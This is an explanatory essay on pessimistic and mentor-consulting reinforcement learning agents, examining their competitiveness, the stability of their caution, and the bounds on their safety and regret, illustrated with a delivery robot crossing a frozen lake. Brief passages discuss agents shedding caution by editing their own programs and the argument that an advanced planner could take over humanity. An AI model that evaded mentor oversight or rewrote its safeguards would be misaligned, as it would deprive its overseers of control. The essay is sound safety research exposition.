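# Can pessimistic and help-seeking AI agents stay competitive and stable?

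## What are pessimistic and help-seeking agents, and why might they lose out or change?

A pessimistic agent chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across the descriptions of the world it finds plausible. A help-seeking agent can hand a decision to a mentor, or ask a question, when it is unsure. The mentor may be a person or an existing program that people already trust. Researchers have proposed both designs, sometimes combined, for work in which some mistakes are permanent, such as surgery, driving or spacecraft control. A cautious agent is one with either or both of these traits.

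The designs respond to a weakness in rules. Engineers can't write a program that forbids every bad outcome, because nobody can list all the bad outcomes in a complex environment. Cohen and Hutter (2020) start from this observation in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels to the houses around a northern lake. Its makers have forbidden it to hit pedestrians, cross private gardens or drive into open water. When the lake freezes in winter, the shortest way to half the customers is straight across it, and no rule forbids that route because ice is not open water. The makers can add a rule about ice, but they will still lack rules for other situations they didn't foresee.

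Cohen and Hutter use "unprecedented events" to mean events that have not yet occurred in the agent's own history, so people may already be able to imagine the danger. The robot's first fall through the ice is unprecedented for the robot, even though anyone in the village could have described it in advance.

### How a learning agent decides

Most of the theory uses reinforcement learning. The agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a number called the reward, trying to collect as much reward as it can. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick each action, given everything that has happened so far. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each action. An agent can hold many world-models at once, each weighted by how strongly the agent believes it.

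The agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability, under that model, of what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. Suppose the robot gives a weight of 60% to a model in which the lake's ice is thick and 40% to one in which it is thin. It then sees fresh sledge tracks leading across. Such tracks had a probability of 60% under the thick-ice model and only 10% under the thin-ice model. The products are 0.36 and 0.04, which rescale to new weights of 90% for thick ice and 10% for thin ice.

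The robot needs more than the weights to decide what to do. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1 to the robot, breaking through the ice is worth 0, and taking the long road around the shore is worth 0.8 whatever the state of the ice. An ordinary Bayesian agent averages these values over its models, which gives 0.9 for crossing and 0.8 for the road, so it drives onto the lake.

If the models and the weights are right, and the makers can bear to lose the occasional robot, this is a good decision. But the models may all be wrong. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, point out that the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated, so a set of hypotheses small enough to compute with is unlikely to include an exact description of it. Bayes' rule still produces weights,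 and the agent can end up confidently wrong. Suppose the ice is thick everywhere except where a warm drain runs into the lake. If none of the robot's models includes a drain, every sledge track it sees makes it more confident that the ice is thick.

A robot that plans for thin ice would also stay off the drain, even if it had never conceived of the drain. This is why worst-case planning against unknown dangers is intuitively appealing, but it protects the agent only if some model in its set predicts a bad enough outcome for the plan in question. Cohen and Hutter allow a set of models so large that it very likely contains the true one, but as a result they cannot guarantee that any real computer could calculate the weights.

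### Why trial and error is no way out

Trying an unfamiliar action is a safe way to learn what it does only if the agent can recover from the result. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which from anything it observes. Trying either action would reveal the answer, but the agent could not then undo its choice. It therefore has no safe way to test an untried action, but if it avoids the action, it may miss the high reward.

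*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the same argument with two possible worlds. In the first, action *a* gives a reward of 1 every round for as long as the agent sticks to it, while action *b* leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. A program that makes the right first move in one world falls into the trap in the other, and choosing at random only spreads the risk over both. More computing power does not help, because before its first move the agent has no evidence about which world it is in.

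Much of learning theory avoids the problem of irreparable mistakes. Some work assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake, or that someone returns it to the start after each attempt, as in a video game. Other work avoids the problem less obviously, by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell is doing perfectly well, since all actions there are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues reply that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. They call such irreparable errors catastrophes.

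An agent can practise in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and this works well if the simulator is faithful. Kosoy has in mind tasks where the simulator leaves out some of the intricacies of the physical world.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) recall that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on flight every day of his life. An agent that refuses to live with that sort of doubt can't explore a little and stop in time, because it has to try everything eventually, including the jump.

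A mentor who already knows the way changes the problem. *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an older test problem with nearly the same name, HeavenHell, which Bonet published in 1998. Heaven and hell lie at the two ends of a fork and may swap places between attempts, and a priest at the far end of the corridor can reveal which is which. The best policy is to walk away from the goal, consult the priest and then come back. The "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut and colleagues has no priest, so help has to come from outside.

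Kosoy argues that a mentor can pass on knowledge more easily by making a decision than by specifying one beforehand, because human knowledge is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive.

Another option is for the mentor to watch the agent and step in when it is about to do something dangerous. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is better when the mentor can reliably spot the danger, since it interferes least with the agent's work, but they doubt that mentors always can. A person may never carry out a disastrous sequence of steps simply because it is long and unfamiliar, and may fail to recognise it for the same reason when an agent begins it. In such cases, it is safer to guide the agent by what the mentor would do than to rely on the mentor to veto dangerous actions.

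### Planning for the worst, and asking

In the lake example, the pessimistic robot compares worst cases. Crossing is worth 0 if the ice is thin, while the road is worth 0.8 either way, so the robot takes the road. It uses its weights only to decide which models to consider. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the pessimism level, β, sets the share of the agent's belief that the worst-case set of models must cover. If β is 95%, the thick-ice model isn't enough because it holds only 90% of the robot's belief, so the set also includes the thin-ice model and the robot takes the road. If β is 85%, the thick-ice model is enough by itself, and the robot crosses the ice, as the averaging agent does.

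Aryal and colleagues work with infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory that lets an agent treat several models as admissible without assigning probabilities to them. They use this approach only for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no grounds for choosing a probability.

The help-seeking robot stops at the shore and calls a fisherman who has crossed the lake for forty winters. Depending on the design, the mentor, here the fisherman, either acts in the agent's place or shows what he would do, and the agent then acts. If he sends the robot across, the customer gets the parcel sooner than the pessimistic robot would have delivered it, and the help-seeking robot learns something about the ice on similar mornings.

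Designs differ in when the agent asks for help. Kosoy's agent delegates when it cannot be confident that its intended action is safe, and the agent of Plaut and colleagues asks when a situation is unlike those it has met before. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks mainly when it guesses that the mentor might do considerably better than the agent's own worst-case estimate. The mentor need not be brilliant, but the designers must trust him not to cause the disaster they fear, so they might choose a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. Plaut and colleagues think first of settings where such a person is already standing by, like the backup driver in an autonomous car.

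A pessimistic agent judges inaction by its worst case, as it does any other plan. If the parcel holds insulin that the patient will need by noon, the worst case of waiting in the garage is dreadful, so a pessimistic robot with a sensible reward will drive. A help-seeking agent passes the decision to someone else, and the work continues once that person decides. Both behaviours differ from abstention, in which a system declines to act or answer and does nothing further, although a badly built cautious agent may end up abstaining.

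Pessimism does discourage trying new things, as Cohen and Hutter intend, so a purely pessimistic robot might circle the lake every winter and never gather the evidence that would change its beliefs. One reason to combine pessimism with help-seeking is that the mentor can try the new action first.

### Three doubts

Cautious agents might lose to bolder ones, do damage by holding back, or stop being cautious. Suppose another firm sends out a robot that simply crosses the ice. On most mornings it arrives earlier, and it needs no fisherman on call. Customers may switch to it, and the careful robot may end up in a warehouse however well it behaves. The patient who needs the insulin also comes to harm if the careful robot takes the long road when the ice would have held, or waits on the shore for the fisherman to answer his telephone. And the robot may be less careful next winter, after it has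 learned more, rewritten part of its own program or gone back to the factory for more training.

A cautious agent is competitive if it is good, fast and cheap enough that users, firms or states do not replace it with a less cautious one. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The pessimistic robot is slower because it takes the long road. The help-seeking robot may match the fisherman's judgement but still cost too much, because someone has to pay him, or be too slow, because it has to wait for his answers. Worst-case planning over a large set of models also uses computing time.

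Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, divides competitiveness slightly differently. He counts speed of operation as part of performance, keeps cost separate, and adds the date by which developers can have the system ready. Which of these matters most depends on the contest. If a single AI project could improve its system so quickly that it gained a decisive lead, a rival design twice as capable at half the price would still lose if it arrived 100 days late. In an economy that AI systems take over gradually, over decades, the date hardly matters, and cost and performance decide the outcome. In a drawn-out struggle between powerful factions, the quality of AI advice would matter most and its price much less. Kokotajlo offers these cases as illustrations, not forecasts. A commenter on LessWrong objected that developers can usually trade performance against cost, so the two make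 up one measure. Help-seeking is a fair example of such a trade, since each extra question improves the agent's decision but takes the mentor's time.

Kokotajlo also raises the general worry that if many AI systems compete, at least one will gain an advantage by cutting corners that the well-behaved ones will not. He adds that this advantage may be small, and that a small advantage decides the outcome only where competition is extremely intense. The prospects of cautious agents therefore depend a good deal on how large their handicap is and how intense the competition is.

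A stable agent keeps its caution as it learns, modifies itself, builds successors and undergoes further training. It can still ask fewer questions over time. Plaut and colleagues want their agent to become self-sufficient eventually, and a robot that has seen the fisherman cross on a hundred cold mornings has good reason to stop calling him. An agent loses its caution when it stops holding back even though the danger is as real and as little understood as before.

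That could happen in several ways. The robot might leave the depot planning to ask at the shore, but no longer want to when it arrives because its view of the worst case has changed after an hour's driving. Theorists call an agent dynamically consistent if it still wants to carry out its earlier plan, and Aryal and colleagues use an updating rule that its inventors designed to preserve this consistency. An agent able to edit its own program might remove the part that makes it wait. Or the makers might retrain the robot to deliver faster, without considering the ice, and find in December that it no longer stops at the shore.

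## How much performance does worst-case planning give up?

A pessimistic agent need not perform worse than its mentor if it has unlimited time. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, asks for help less and less often, and probably never causes an unprecedented event on its own. But a firm choosing between delivery robots doesn't have unlimited time, and the mentor may be a low standard. How much performance pessimism gives up over a few months, or against a less pessimistic rival, depends heavily on the pessimism level β. The safety result seems to need a much higher β than the one at which Cohen and Hutter argue for good performance.

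### The agent, step by step

At every step, the agent updates its weights and then ranks the world-models from heaviest to lightest. It adds models to its worst-case set in that order until their combined weight exceeds β, and ignores the rest.

A plan's value under one world-model is the average reward that the model predicts for it, with later rewards counting for less. A reward *k* steps away counts for γ^k of a reward now, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Cohen and Hutter scale the total so that values run from 0 to 1. The agent then picks the plan with the highest worst-case value over its set of world-models, which they call the pessimistic value.

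Before acting, the agent decides whether to call the mentor. It holds a second set of hypotheses, called mentor-models, about how the mentor picks actions, and it updates their weights only after steps where the mentor acted. It draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, favoring models with more weight, and calculates how much reward the modeled mentor would collect in the modeled world. If that reward exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the real mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the pessimistic value is zero, meaning that every plan earns nothing under some model in the set.

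The robot at the lake can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose each morning is a separate problem and β is 95%, which makes the pessimistic value 0.8, from taking the road. The random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the robot thinks the fisherman is equally likely to cross or to take the road. If the robot draws a fisherman who crosses and a world with thick ice, the imagined value is 1, which is 0.2 above the pessimistic value. It then calls if the random amount is smaller than 0.2, which happens one time in ten. No other draw gives more than 0.8, so none of the others leads to a call. The chance of a call is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 4.5%, about one morning in 22.

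### Why it catches up with its mentor

A world-model that keeps predicting wrongly loses its weight and drops out of the worst-case set. The models that remain come to predict the results of the agent's actual actions correctly. Even the worst case among them is then accurate about those results, so the agent is no longer pessimistic about its familiar plans.

The models' predictions about the mentor's behaviour could still differ if the agent rarely saw it. But if the mentor kept a real advantage, the agent would keep handing over with at least some minimum probability, because the true world-model and the true mentor-model never lose all their weight and the agent would keep drawing that pair. It would then see the mentor work for stretches of two steps, three steps, four steps and so on. For each length, the models' predictions of what the mentor achieves would converge, and the pessimistic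 planner would copy the mentor if that earned more reward. Any remaining advantage would have to come from rewards after the stretch ends, and discounting shrinks those towards nothing as the stretches get longer, so the advantage can't last.

The agent asks for help less often for the same reason. When it expects the mentor to do no better than its own plan, the random threshold for asking is almost never low enough to trigger a call.

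Cohen and Hutter's performance result compares the agent with the mentor starting from whatever state the agent has reached, a kind of standard that Plaut and colleagues reject. A robot at the bottom of the lake would count as matching the fisherman, because the fisherman's performance would also be measured from the bottom of the lake. The result is therefore useful only if something else keeps the agent out of such situations.

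### Beating a coin-flipper

Cohen and Hutter wondered whether an extremely pessimistic agent would become a copy of its mentor. They found a toy case in which it does not, for any value of β. At each step the agent chooses between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so it earns 3/4 per step on average.

The agent must eventually do at least that well looking forward from every step, including those on which it picks tails, the lower reward. Suppose that, counting from such a step, it never picked heads more times than tails. Its best option would then be to alternate, starting with tails, because earlier rewards count for more. That is worth 1/2 + γ/(2(1 + γ)), or 0.737 with a discount factor of 0.9, which is less than 3/4. The agent must therefore pick heads more than half the time.

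With γ at 0.9, Cohen and Hutter's proof implies that the agent picks heads on at least 51% of steps. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the average reward is at least about 0.755, less than 1% more than a mentor who ignores the difference would earn. The agent may do far better, since always picking heads would earn 1. This is the only case in which they prove that the agent surpasses its mentor.

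### Why it leaves new things to the mentor

The safety result covers any event that a program could recognise within the computing limits the designers set for the world-models. Nobody has to write that program or even describe the event. As β approaches 1, the chance that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time falls to zero, though the mentor may still cause it.

In this example, the event is the robot driving onto the ice. One of the agent's models matches the true world until the robot does this, but then predicts that reward stops forever. Until then, no observation can distinguish this model from the true one, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. If β is high enough for the worst-case set to include the model in which reward stops, any plan that begins by driving onto the ice has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks a plan with a better worst case, or asks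 the mentor if there is none.

This protection fails only if the reward-stops model drops out of the set, which would require misleading observations to greatly reduce the true model's weight and the reward-stops model's weight along with it. By Doob's martingale inequality, the true model's weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value, and at most a 0.1% chance of ever falling to a thousandth.

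The argument applies to good events as well as bad ones, because nobody has told the agent which is which. If the village builds a bridge across the narrow end of the lake, the robot won't be the first to use it. It has to wait until the fisherman sends it across. Once he has, and rewards keep coming, the robot can rule out the model in which using the bridge ends everything, and from then on it may use the bridge freely. The same goes for the ice. One crossing on the fisherman's orders sets a precedent for driving on ice, though not for driving on ice over a warm drain. (By the same reasoning, the agent expects no benefit from causing an unprecedented change, which matters for whether it would rewrite itself.)

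In the coin-flip example, suppose an observer watches the choices of heads and tails until she is 99% sure that they don't come from a fair coin. If the mentor made every choice, she would probably never become that sure. With the agent involved, she is certain to, if the bias she is looking for is small enough. But the safety result implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost never causes an unprecedented event, and her becoming sure is such an event. The mentor must therefore usually make the choice that convinces her. Presumably the agent avoids heads when one more would convince her, falls behind, calls the mentor, and goes back to favouring heads after one of the mentor's own flips has convinced her.

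### How high β has to be

Cohen and Hutter show that the chance of the agent never causing a given event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the agent's initial weight on the true world-model, and c_E is the weight of the reward-stops model for the event divided by the weight of the true model. An event that is complicated to describe has a low c_E, at least if the agent gives complicated models less weight, as is usual.

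They put no numbers into the formula, so these figures are only illustrative, and generous. Suppose the agent starts with half its belief on the true model, so w(μ) = 0.5, and the event needs ten extra bits of description, each halving the weight, so c_E = 2^-10, or 1/1,024. The product is 1/2,048. To bring the bound on failure down to 1%, 1 − β must be no more than 0.01/2,048, so β must be at least about 0.999995. At β = 0.99, the formula gives 1 − 0.01 × 2,048, or about −19.5. Since a probability can't be below zero, the bound is uninformative, and it remains so until β passes 0.9995.

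When the bound is empty, the theorem gives no assurance of safety, but the agent isn't necessarily dangerous. At 99%, though, the agent could lose the protection, because the reward-stops model in this example holds about 0.05% of the agent's belief, which fits within the 1% that it ignores.

Ten bits can pick out only one event in about a thousand. An event such as "a patient's family loses trust in the hospital" would take far more bits to express in terms of a robot's sensor readings. Every extra bit halves the permitted 1 − β, so at 30 bits the agent can ignore at most about five parts in a trillion of its belief.

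Supervised practice helps with one of the two factors. Cohen and Hutter note that if the mentor takes all the actions for a while first, the agent can start acting with substantial weight on the true model, which is why 0.5 isn't absurd. But practice doesn't raise c_E, because the true model and the reward-stops model make identical predictions until the event occurs. Still, the same 1% simultaneously covers every event with a c_E of 2^-10 or more. Protection against each event depends on the true model's weight staying high enough, so a designer doesn't have to add up a separate risk for each.

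### Would a 99% pessimist outperform people?

Cohen and Hutter think a fairly pessimistic agent would probably still beat a human mentor by a modest margin, though they acknowledge that they have no proof. They argue informally that an agent with no pessimism is close to optimal by definition, while people don't seem to be, so a fairly pessimistic agent should keep some of that advantage if performance doesn't drop suddenly as β rises. They also ask how often people fail to notice and use patterns that, given what they have seen, are 99% likely to be real. Their hesitant answer is "very often", and a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to use such patterns.

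This seems plausible for 99%, but in the example above, the safety theorem gives no assurance at that level. At 0.999995, the argument would depend on how often people miss patterns with at most about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being a coincidence. People probably miss some of those too, but surely far fewer.

The higher standard doesn't always cause much delay. Suppose each new observation is twice as likely if the pattern is real as it would be by chance. Going from 99% confidence to 99.9995% then takes about eleven more observations. A system that routes parcels or sets prices could collect those in a morning. A surgeon considering a new operation, or a firm deciding whether to enter a new country, could need years to collect them, and a rival satisfied with 99% would act first.

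More observations don't help with some patterns. The robot may become quite sure from the sledge tracks and the temperature that the ice is thick. But if nobody has ever sent it onto the ice and β is high enough for the safety result to apply, it still won't drive there, because nothing it has seen is evidence against the model in which reward stops once it does. It can outperform the fisherman by choosing better among actions that have a precedent, as the coin-flip agent does. It can also do things that are new only in some complicated respect, since the models that forbid those have too little weight to be in the set. If most of the profit in an industry comes from being first to try something simple and new, a very pessimistic agent will earn little of it without a mentor who likes trying new things.

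### Time and computing power

Neither performance result limits how long the agent might take to get there. Its value approaches the mentor's and its questions become increasingly rare, but this could take a million steps or a trillion, so a buyer couldn't use these results to compare two robots over a season. Cohen and Hutter wanted finite bounds, but explain that nobody had found any for the performance of agents in worlds as general as theirs. In such worlds, traps make it impossible to bound regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, if the reference is the best possible policy. Finite bounds do exist with a mentor and stronger assumptions about the world.

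The agent also can't be built as defined. Even if a computer could calculate the weights, planning would take far too much computation. The published algorithm goes through every possible future up to the point where discounting makes the rest negligible. Suppose there are 4 actions and 10 possible combinations of observation and reward, and γ is 0.99. To get the value right to within 0.01, the algorithm must look 459 steps ahead, over roughly 10^735 futures. Cohen and Hutter offer the design as a model for practical approximations, and they say that the agent is only tractable when its set of models is very simple. It is an open question whether an approximation would keep the guarantees.

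A simpler worst-case learner, proposed by Heger in the 1990s, judges each action by the worst return that could possibly follow, however unlikely. Cohen and Hutter report, citing a 2015 survey by García and Fernández, that Gaskett tested such extreme pessimism in 2003 and found that it did more harm than good. This may be because the method can't rank actions that share the same worst case, such as roads out of the depot that could all conceivably end in a breakdown. Gaskett proposed a milder version, which assumes that at each future step there is some fixed probability of taking the worst action instead of the best.

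Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids Heger's extreme because β is always less than 1, which lets it ignore the least likely disasters. If β were exactly 1, every action would have some model in which it ended all reward. The pessimistic value would then be zero at every step, and the agent would always call the mentor. It would be harmless if the mentor were, but the mentor would do all the work. Gaskett's finding therefore doesn't refute the design, but it suggests that the agent stops being useful at some β below 1, and nobody has measured that value.

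More recent methods limit how bad the worst case can be by restricting which models the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter object that an older family of robust planners needs approximate probabilities for moving between states, and needs them for every state. To learn these, someone must already have observed every failure the planner is supposed to avoid. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) addresses a more manageable problem, in which the agent plans for the worst case across a finite list of models chosen by its user. Most robust learners instead consider every model within a certain distance of one reference model, which gives the user less control over which alternatives count as plausible. A short list makes the calculation feasible, but it has the same problem as rules, because the user has to think of the warm drain before the robot can plan for it.

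### Why a bolder agent may do worse

A rival could make up for all this by exploring more. Theorists call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in any world that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its position. This is a stronger guarantee than matching a mentor. But Cohen and colleagues prove that in a world where chances of destruction keep arising, an asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, with probability 1.

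The proof starts by showing that such an agent must try everything, over and over. Suppose it has jumped off the roof *n* times and never intends to jump again. In some possible world that has looked exactly like this one so far, the next jump brings maximum reward forever. An agent that never jumps again would never find out, so in that world it would remain suboptimal forever. It must therefore jump again, however many times it has already jumped. If each attempt at something carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and the agent will make infinitely many. It can avoid destruction only if it loses access to the means of destruction, which is what the paper means by "incapacitated". The paper compares this with a mental hospital that doesn't let its patients have pens.

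The result assumes that the true world contains no heaven, meaning no way to stay close to maximum reward forever. The outcome is the same for the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents even without that assumption.

But a commercial rival doesn't need to be asymptotically optimal. An ordinary Bayesian agent explores while the expected gain is worth the risk, and then stops. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 at every step from then on. The agent assigns a 50% chance to the date never coming and 25% to its having already come, and spreads the rest over later dates. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the second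 action will ever give a reward is down to 1 in 103, and further attempts aren't worth the lost reward.

Cohen and colleagues don't apply a pessimistic agent to this problem, but we can easily work out what one would do on its own. The model in which the date never comes has the most weight, so it is in the worst-case set at any β. Under that model, one try lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.45, so the pessimist never tries. By its own beliefs, it gives up at least 0.0875 out of 0.5875, or about 15%. A mentor can recover much of this loss. An agent that thinks the mentor might use the second action will ask from time to time, and if the date has passed, a single demonstration proves it.

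Relying on a mentor for exploration worked in a small experiment. Cohen and colleagues built an agent called Mentee, which isn't pessimistic but leaves all its exploring to a mentor. It asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. They placed it on a grid of 100 cells with walls, dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and traps that took away 30 points at every step forever. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7% of its steps.

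This is decent evidence that an agent can learn from a weak mentor and then outperform it, as long as the mentor knows where the dangers are. It is weaker evidence about competition, since the mentor gave Mentee information about the traps that its rivals never had. It also doesn't test pessimism. Cohen and colleagues point out that Mentee explores safely but might still end up in disaster when acting on its own beliefs, which pessimism is supposed to prevent.

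### Copying the mentor instead

A designer who wants an agent to perform as well as a trusted mentor and ask fewer questions over time could train it to imitate the mentor, without using rewards or planning for worst cases. Cohen and Hutter concede that an imitator could be expected to achieve both aims, as their agent does. Its safety guarantee might be weaker, depending on the details, but it would mostly do what the mentor would do.

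Theoretical guarantees for imitation are stronger in one respect. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives finite bounds on an imitator's errors in environments that never reset and are as general as the pessimistic agent's, where earlier results covered only behaviour in the limit. Imitation is an easier problem than earning reward, so this is no criticism of the pessimistic agent, but a buyer might well prefer a bound on errors to a guarantee that holds only in the limit.

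In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter also argue that an advanced imitator of humans would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and few would accept extinction if they did, so a program that did both would be an extremely poor imitation. By contrast, they see a real threat in agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible. One objection, which they attribute to Krueger, is that "achieve this as well as possible" may be a simpler idea than "achieve this as a person would", so an imitator might learn the first by mistake. They answer that a program clever enough to take over the world could distinguish human planning from perfect planning, and that its training rewards it for doing so.

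Even with its safeguard, the pessimistic agent is a long-term planner, so it carries more risk than an imitator and needs more computing. Cohen and Hutter justify the added risk and computing on the grounds that the agent may significantly outperform some mentors. An imitator of the coin-flipper would earn 3/4 forever, and an imitator of a mediocre surgeon would remain mediocre, although it might still sell well if it were cheap and always available. Pessimism is worthwhile where the mentor leaves a lot of reward unclaimed and the agent can collect it by doing familiar things better.

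## How often must an agent ask for help before it can manage alone?

The pessimistic agent asks its mentor less and less often, but the theorems about it don't limit how long that takes. Plaut and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) give rates for a help-seeking agent that does no worst-case planning. They prove that its average regret per step, measured against the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks for help both shrink towards zero. How fast they shrink depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. On a generous reading of the bounds, an agent that needs one or two numbers could be fairly independent within days, while an agent that needs ten would take longer than the universe has existed.

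### Acting when the situation is familiar

The agent gets a single attempt in a world where it can't undo some of its moves. The world has infinitely many possible states, and the agent may never meet the same one twice. It starts with no knowledge and learns only from the mentor's answers, because the algorithm doesn't use rewards. The researchers measure regret by comparing two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the robot sinks in its run while the fisherman keeps driving along the road in the other, the accident adds to the robot's regret on every later step.

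At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then searches its record of earlier unfamiliar states for the most similar one in which the mentor took that action. If it finds one similar enough to the current state, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the answer and adds it to its record. So a robot that proposes to cross the ice goes ahead only if its record includes a similar enough morning when the fisherman crossed the ice rather than taking the road.

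The rule works only if an action that was safe in one state is probably safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another state, the result differs from that of the mentor's choice in the current state by at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two states. Suppose L is 0.02 per degree of air temperature, and the fisherman has crossed the lake at −10°C. If the robot copies him at −8°C, its risk of disaster is at most four percentage points higher than if it did what he would do at −8°C.

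A lot depends on how one measures distance. On a map, the ice over a warm drain is right next to solid ice, though it is more dangerous. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a suitable description has to place them far apart. The agent needs to know exactly how far it is from the nearest relevant state under that description, though it doesn't need to know the description itself. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

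In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports how existing detectors performed in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. The agent could hand over to a mentor for the rest of the level, but several established detectors were no better than random at choosing when to do so. One of the two best methods asked for help with a fixed probability on every step. This worked because a level that takes unusually long is a sign that something is wrong, and because running to the wall does no damage in CoinRun. The method would work poorly where a mistake made before asking could do damage, as with a robot on thin ice.

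### Why similarity is not enough

Even a perfect sense of distance doesn't guarantee safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

The proof divides the range of possible states into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent choose in the next section. The wrong action is only slightly dangerous, because local generalization limits how quickly the risk can rise within a section. But there are more sections than questions, and the small risks add up. Suppose L is 1, and the agent faces a million steps spread over 10,000 sections but can ask only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half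 of them wrong. That makes about 450,000 wrong steps with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so its chance of getting through all the steps safely is roughly 1 in 77,000.

To escape this result, the researchers assume that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One such class is "cross if the ice is thicker than a certain amount", where the agent only has to find the amount. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For the ice rules it is 1, because no such rule crosses thinner ice but refuses thicker ice. The VC dimension must be finite, and the world must not be able to target troublesome states too precisely. If it can, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

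The designer must therefore already know a class of rules that contains the mentor's rule. This requirement is easier to meet for a fisherman who goes by thickness than for one who goes by forty years of instinct, but instinct is the sort of knowledge Kosoy wanted mentors to supply.

### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

The main proof builds from an easy problem to the hard one in three stages, called reductions. It starts with a learner that is given the right answer after every prediction. If the class of rules is simple enough, the learner's total number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit or grows only with the logarithm of time. Plaut and colleagues then give the learner the answer only on randomly chosen steps. The bound on mistakes grows at most in proportion as answers become rarer, so with one answer in ten it is at most ten times as high.

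The analysis so far assumes that no mistake is catastrophic. To allow for dangerous mistakes, the researchers add the familiarity rule, which limits the damage from each one to L times the largest distance that still counts as familiar. The designer sets a shorter distance for a longer run, so the bound on the total extra risk over the run falls towards zero as the planned run gets longer.

The last stage shows that an agent with this protection also earns about as much reward as its mentor, without any change to the algorithm. The safety guarantee limits the two ways the agent can fall short, which are acting worse than the mentor would in the same state and reaching worse states than the mentor would. Because the agent doesn't use rewards, it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, so the guarantee holds for every permitted definition. The researchers can therefore choose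 definitions that track how the agent moves between states, and show that it rarely reaches states the mentor would have avoided. Over T steps, the agent's regret, or total shortfall in reward, is at most T + 1 times the bound on total extra risk. Since that bound shrinks as T grows, the regret grows more slowly than T.

### How long the apprenticeship lasts

Both bounds grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension of the state space, the number of separate measurements that describe a situation. Dividing by T gives an average of T^(−1/(2n+2)) per step. A robot that judges the ice by temperature alone has n = 1. After a million steps, the bound on its average regret is about 0.03, on a scale where the best reward per step is 1. If it also considers snow depth, wind, the weight of its load and six other measurements, n is 10 and the bound is about 0.53.

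| Measurements (n) | Average bound after a million steps | Steps until the average is 0.1 | Time at one step a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10^4 | 3 hours |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10^6 | 12 days |
| 5 | 0.32 | 10^12 | 32,000 years |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10^22 | 300 trillion years |

These figures are generous because they ignore constants and slower-growing factors. The regret bound also includes the logarithm of T (about 14 at a million steps), the complexity of the mentor's class of rules, and L. The logarithm alone raises the bound for ten measurements well above 1, which makes it uninformative.

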